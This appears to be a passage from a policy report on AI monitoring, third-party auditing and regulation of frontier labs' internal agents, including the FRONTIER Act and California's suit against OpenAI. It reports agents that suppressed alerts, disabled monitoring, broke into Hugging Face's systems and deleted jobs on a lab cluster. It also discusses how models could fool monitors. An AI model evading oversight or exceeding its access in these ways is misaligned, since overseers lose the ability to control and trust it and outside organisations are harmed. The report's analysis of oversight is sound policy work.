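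Labs may soon have more reason to want better evidence about monitoring. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on November 30 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, with the first threshold depending on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested setting common benchmarks partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity tracks the model's capability, so the industry would still need to agree on a test of the monitor. If developers adopted such a threshold, a lab whose monitor fell short could not build its next model, and using a vendor's monitor might be the quickest fix.

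### Outside assessment and internal audit

The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, says in its report on third-party assessments that these can "complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes". It argues that internal teams know their own systems best, while outsiders bring independence, special expertise and a fresh view. The report describes practices that the Forum's members use or are considering, and is not binding on them.

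The Forum says outside assessors can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test a model with their own methods, or supplement the developer's staff. A monitoring vendor's role is closest to the last of these, because it extends the lab's capacity instead of judging its results. But the Forum has in mind specialists who design particular tests, such as biologists, not software that runs every day. Its position therefore does not directly support buying a monitor, but it does not object to one as long as the lab keeps control of its own safety process.

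The Forum's conditions for access would readily apply to a vendor. Assessors should receive only the minimum information they need, with special protection for training data and model weights, and should show that they can handle sensitive material before they get any. The Forum also acknowledges that reviewing safety cases on paper has a weakness, because documents describe how a system should work and may not match how it does. Such a review would not have revealed that Anthropic's biological filters were switched off.

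Internal auditors could look for that kind of gap. They check whether a company's controls work, and report directly to its board instead of to the managers who run the controls. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose adapting this practice, which is standard in banks and listed companies. They found little evidence that assurance at AI developers extended beyond particular models and safeguards to company-wide governance and controls.

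Monitoring would fall under system-level audits, which test logging, access controls and incident response in live operation. An auditor could pick a computing cluster, list every agent that ran on it last week and check how many of their sessions reached the monitor. That would test the first claim in the safety case about copied weights, which a monitoring vendor usually cannot do. The auditor could run the same check whether the lab bought the monitor or built it in-house.

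The audit team can include outsiders. Gomez and colleagues compare in-house, outsourced and mixed teams, and favour a mixed one in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. The executive could see the most sensitive material and give the specialists only what each task requires, perhaps in a closed room or for a limited time. A lab that fears leaks may find this easier to accept than a permanent outside supplier.

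One objection to audits is that an auditor may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company led by its founders. Another is that frequent audits take up the time of the safety staff they are meant to help, while infrequent ones go out of date. Gomez and colleagues cite a major model release roughly every 110 days, so about three releases would pass between annual audits. They think audits of systems stay valid longer than audits of models, because logging and access controls change more slowly. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitors have changed within months, so a yearly audit would probably be too infrequent for them.

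### Security as a reason to refuse

Even if a vendor's monitor improved a safety case, a lab's security staff could object to it. A November 2026 Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, shows why they might. Five people familiar with the matter said employees had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals.

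One worry was broad internal access. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could read the code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. AI agents have made this more dangerous because they can search through what would once have been too much material for an intruder. OpenAI responded that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

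A vendor's engineer connecting a monitor to OpenAI's agents would need to read some code, and with a shared repository might be able to read a great deal more. OpenAI could reasonably refuse this access until it had separated its projects better. It has reportedly started on that sort of work. In August, according to one of Reuters' sources, the executive in charge of securing its internal systems moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

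The other worry weakens the case for building monitors in-house. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. Employees often changed these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always tested. OpenAI replied that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. If the sources' account is right, OpenAI might have checked a purchased monitor more strictly than one it built itself, since its Preparedness Framework already called for vetting suppliers.

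Employees can also be a security risk, so labs cannot assume that material is safe just because only staff can see it. In October, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel. The charge is unproven.

Outsiders have broken into labs' systems without any contract. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to get into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, then reached internal systems including the shared repository. In late October another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked Anthropic and entered Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic user records.

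OpenAI responded to the second break-in by hiring Cathedral, the firm behind it. Mediafax reported that OpenAI announced on November 3 that Cathedral's researchers would work with its own teams to challenge its defences. OpenAI was evidently willing to bring in an outside firm with a skill it wanted, even one that had just broken into a competitor. A monitoring vendor is only partly comparable, because Cathedral was joining a planned security exercise, while a monitor would need access for as long as it ran.

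## What laws and the White House accord require

OpenAI and Anthropic have no known legal duty to use third-party monitoring software. The rules that apply to them mostly require plans, reports and notice of incidents, and let each lab choose its own safeguards. A federal bill would require the largest labs to hire outsiders to assess how well they monitor their models, including models they use only internally.

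### The rules so far

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers can sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code expects signatories to keep monitoring their riskiest models after release and, with some exceptions, to have independent evaluators test them. Signatories can do the monitoring with their own software. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes another requirement, that a report on a model describe its use in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Anthropic monitors its agents with Claude models, so its reports on those models would presumably have to mention this.

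California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, send the state a summary every quarter, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is similar, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and requires them to register. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found no independent verification mechanism in either law as of January 2026. Officials who read the quarterly summaries therefore have to rely on the lab's own account of what its monitors cover.

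Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the federal bill lists it with SB 53 and RAISE as a closely related statute. Two other California bills, as introduced in 2025, concerned who may vouch for a lab's safeguards, not where the lab gets its monitor. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state.

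On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes's *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs*. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so the labs have a lot of room to interpret it. OpenAI, for example, counts its limited November assessments towards its commitments.

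| Instrument | Date | Monitoring | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Applies from August 2, 2025 | Signatories monitor their riskiest models after release | Independent tests of those models, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force from January 1, 2026 | No specific duty, but quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | No independent verification |
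| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California | No independent verification |
| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | Internal controls | External auditor, voluntary |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Not law | Outsiders would assess the lab's "risk-monitoring" | Annual audit, plus ongoing assessment of the largest labs |

### Gaps in the rules on internal deployment

Kwon and Casper attribute the weak coverage of internal deployment to product regulation, under which a company's duties begin when it puts a product on the market. A lab's internal agents may never reach the market, or may do months of risky work before being released.

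These rules may not cover every AI system that a developer uses internally. The EU Act covers systems that a developer puts into service for its "own use", but exempts those developed and deployed solely for scientific research. A coding agent that both runs experiments and repairs the billing system would probably not qualify for the exemption, but one that only writes training code might. The California and New York laws mention internal use explicitly, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither defines "extensively", a word that helps determine when the duties apply. Regulators could enforce the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a separate federal proposal from 2025, only once a developer had released a system outside the company.

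Another weakness is that neither state defines which changes to a system would require the developer to update its disclosures between reports. If a lab cut the share of traffic its monitor reads from 25% to 1% the day after submitting a summary, it might not have to disclose this for three months. The EU Code requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but lets the developer decide what counts as material.

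Regulators know little about labs' internal systems beyond what the labs tell them, and this is the hardest gap to close. Customers, researchers and journalists soon find faults in a released model, but hardly anyone outside the company sees an internal one. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in from the victim, five days before OpenAI acknowledged its part. The agent that deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster harmed nobody outside the company, so the public knows about it only because Anthropic reported it. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, since regulators need information to oversee the labs and can get it only through oversight.

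They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. A similar arrangement at a lab would need no vendor, because inspectors could read the output of the lab's own monitor. The inspectors would still need a way to learn about systems the monitor did not cover.

### What labs could disclose

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues propose a list of things labs should disclose about internal models, under the headings of capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Several concern monitoring:

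- which monitoring systems the lab uses, including any probes or classifiers
- whether it has tested if a model can consistently fool the monitors
- how the models score on tests of whether their reasoning is open to monitoring
- which behaviours it looks for, and what it plans to do if it finds them
- how long agents work without human steering
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews

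Charnock, Moreno and colleagues define an internally deployed model more broadly than usual, as any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or maintaining the lab's infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. Kwon and Casper limit the term to systems available only inside the developer, which would exclude an agent that Anthropic both sells and uses to write its own training code. The broader definition suits monitoring better because the danger depends on what the agent can reach inside the lab.

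Disclosing details of a lab's workflow could help competitors, and disclosing details of its safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model get around them. The proposed solution is to publish summaries and give the rest confidentially to regulators or trusted third parties, much as Anthropic already does with its monitors' weak points.

The list covers which monitors a lab has but not what share of agents' activity they read, a figure that would have been very useful in 2026. A lab could truthfully describe an excellent monitor without mentioning that it covered only 0.2% of the traffic where the lab's incidents happened. GovAI's proposal to publish coverage for each type of deployment would supply that figure. Neither proposal would push a lab towards a vendor, since a lab can provide all this information about a monitor it built itself.

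### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require outside assessment and apply it to internal use. The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places more duties on larger companies. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, which OpenAI almost certainly meets and Anthropic probably does.

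Each large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complied. Auditors could examine records and systems and speak to staff, though the developer could make them work on its premises and forbid them to copy material or take notes. The developer could not tie the auditors' pay to the result. It would have to publish a redacted report and explain the nature of the redactions. Readers of the October summary by METR and Redwood could not learn the nature of its redactions.

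Such an audit checks whether a lab kept the commitments in its own framework. If the framework met the government's minimum requirements, a lab that committed to monitoring 5% of agent sessions and did so would pass, no matter how much the monitor missed.

The bill is stricter for very large developers, which would have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to assess continually whether their safeguards are adequate. The verifier would report to the lab and the government simultaneously at least every six months, and describe any material limits on its access. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the fault and the lab had failed to fix it.

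None of this requires a lab to buy a monitor, but the bill gives verifiers access to whatever they reasonably need for assessment and "ongoing monitoring", and applicants for a licence must list the technologies they plan to use. A verifier might therefore ask for a permanent feed from the lab's monitor or to run its own software. A vendor could then sell to the verifier instead of the lab.

The bill would also let the government order a lab to suspend or restrict internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, which could include better monitoring, and perhaps third-party monitoring if officials no longer trusted the lab's own. This is the most direct way the bill could lead to compulsory third-party monitoring, but it would apply only in an emergency.

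The bill's incident-reporting rule could discourage labs that fear bad publicity from monitoring closely, because better monitoring would bring more reports, sooner. A developer would have to report a loss of control, or a model's attempt to deceive its developer and subvert monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe the incident had happened. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so its report would have been due by July 23. Had a monitor raised a convincing alarm on July 11, the report would have been due by July 14. A lab that never detected an incident would have nothing to report. Audits would work against this incentive by exposing gaps in what a lab monitors.

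The bill is a long way from becoming law. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

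Democrats won majorities in both houses in early November, and Trahan has been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may advance it without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes. Her version would add audit and disclosure requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. These requirements would bring the rules closer to the internal research agents that most need monitoring. Her version would also override only weaker state laws, whereas the July version would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk.

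If the July version became law at the start of 2027, the first compliance audits would be due by the start of 2028. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest labs would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Ongoing assessment might therefore not begin until mid-2028. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

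### California's suit against OpenAI

A court could act sooner than Congress. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the necessary "safeguards and monitoring", according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

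California alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also calls this conduct a public nuisance, arguing that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own reports, including its statement to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites the company's October disclosure that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

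OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for detecting misaligned agents. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists injunctions, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Neither news account mentions an order to adopt a particular kind of monitoring. If the state won, an order to keep monitors running during dangerous tests would fit its complaint well, since OpenAI's monitors were off during the test that led to the attack. The judge might also want an outsider to check that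 OpenAI obeyed, but would have little reason to choose the monitoring software.

The injunction probably matters more than the penalties. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, they would owe $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted every person who read a misleading statement.

The claim about misleading statements gives every lab a reason to keep evidence for what it says about its monitors. A lab that advertises monitoring of "most" deployments should be able to show which deployments it monitored and when. A lab could also protect itself by saying less in public, which would make outside scrutiny harder. Rules that require disclosure would limit how much it could withhold.

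### Four levels of assurance

The laws don't specify how far an auditor should trust the records a lab provides. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification that can withstand deception. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion and don't specify which products a lab should use.

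AAL-1, the lowest level, matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, require auditors to take even less on trust. At AAL-4, auditors should be able to rule out significant deception by the company.

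If a lab claimed to monitor all its internal coding agents, an AAL-1 auditor might read the lab's description of the monitor and check a sample of logs the lab had selected. An AAL-2 auditor could choose which clusters to examine, interview the engineers and compare the monitor's records with the lab's other logs. Both auditors could use records from the lab's own software.

At AAL-4, the auditor cannot rely on the lab's logs alone, because a dishonest lab could edit them or leave out a whole cluster. The auditor would need evidence from something the lab could not alter, such as software under the auditor's control or tamper-resistant meters on the hardware. Some outside monitoring technology therefore becomes hard to avoid at AAL-4. AAL-3 might need it too, depending on how much the auditor still takes on trust.

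This technology could be a meter instead of a runtime monitor. To test the claim about coding agents, the auditor could measure how much text the models produced and compare it with how much reached the lab's monitor. If meters recorded a trillion tokens in a week and the monitor's logs accounted for 900 billion, a tenth of the activity would be missing from the logs. The auditor could find this out without reading transcripts or judging any agent's behaviour. A lab should find a meter easier to accept than a vendor's monitor because the meter exposes much less.

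Labs could also adopt outside software before AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They want periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, further reviews after major incidents or releases, and continuous automated checks of things that change quickly, such as configuration. A daily check that every safeguard was on might have caught the fault that left Anthropic's biological filters off for almost a year. The lab could run such a check itself and send the results to the auditor, but the auditor would then have to trust the lab to report failures.

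### Vendor tools or better records

At least at first, audits seem more likely to make labs improve their records than buy monitors. A lab facing an annual compliance audit has to show that it followed its framework. The cheapest way to do that is to log all agent activity, keep the logs where neither agents nor engineers can change them, and record what happened to every flag. Such records could also have exposed the unmonitored activity behind the worst failures of 2026. A vendor's monitor would not fill a gap in the logs, and would give the auditor another company to investigate. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab that made a significant change to its framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days. Replacing the main monitor might count as such a change, which would give the lab a small reason to keep the old one.

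Vendors would have a better argument if the law required an assessment of whether a lab's safeguards were adequate. A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act could lose its licence for approving weak safeguards, so it would have good reason to recommend improvements when in doubt. If a lab's monitor shared its agents' blind spots, an obvious recommendation would be to add a second monitor built on another company's model. The lab could refuse, but that would look bad if an accident followed.

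Audits might also create demand for third-party monitors among smaller developers. A company that has just crossed the $1 billion threshold may not have a team to build a monitor and test it against thousands of attacks. It could buy one whose documentation auditors already know from other customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have less need to buy one.

A vendor would probably have to choose between selling to a lab and auditing it. The FRONTIER Act bars a company from auditing a lab's compliance if either has a financial interest in the other, and requires verifiers and their subcontractors to meet conflict-of-interest rules that Commerce would write. The bill's definitions don't settle whether a software licence counts as a financial interest. If it does, Apollo could not both sell Watcher to OpenAI and audit OpenAI's compliance. Such a rule would help specialist vendors that do no assessments,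 because some of their best-qualified competitors might stay out of the market to protect their auditing work.
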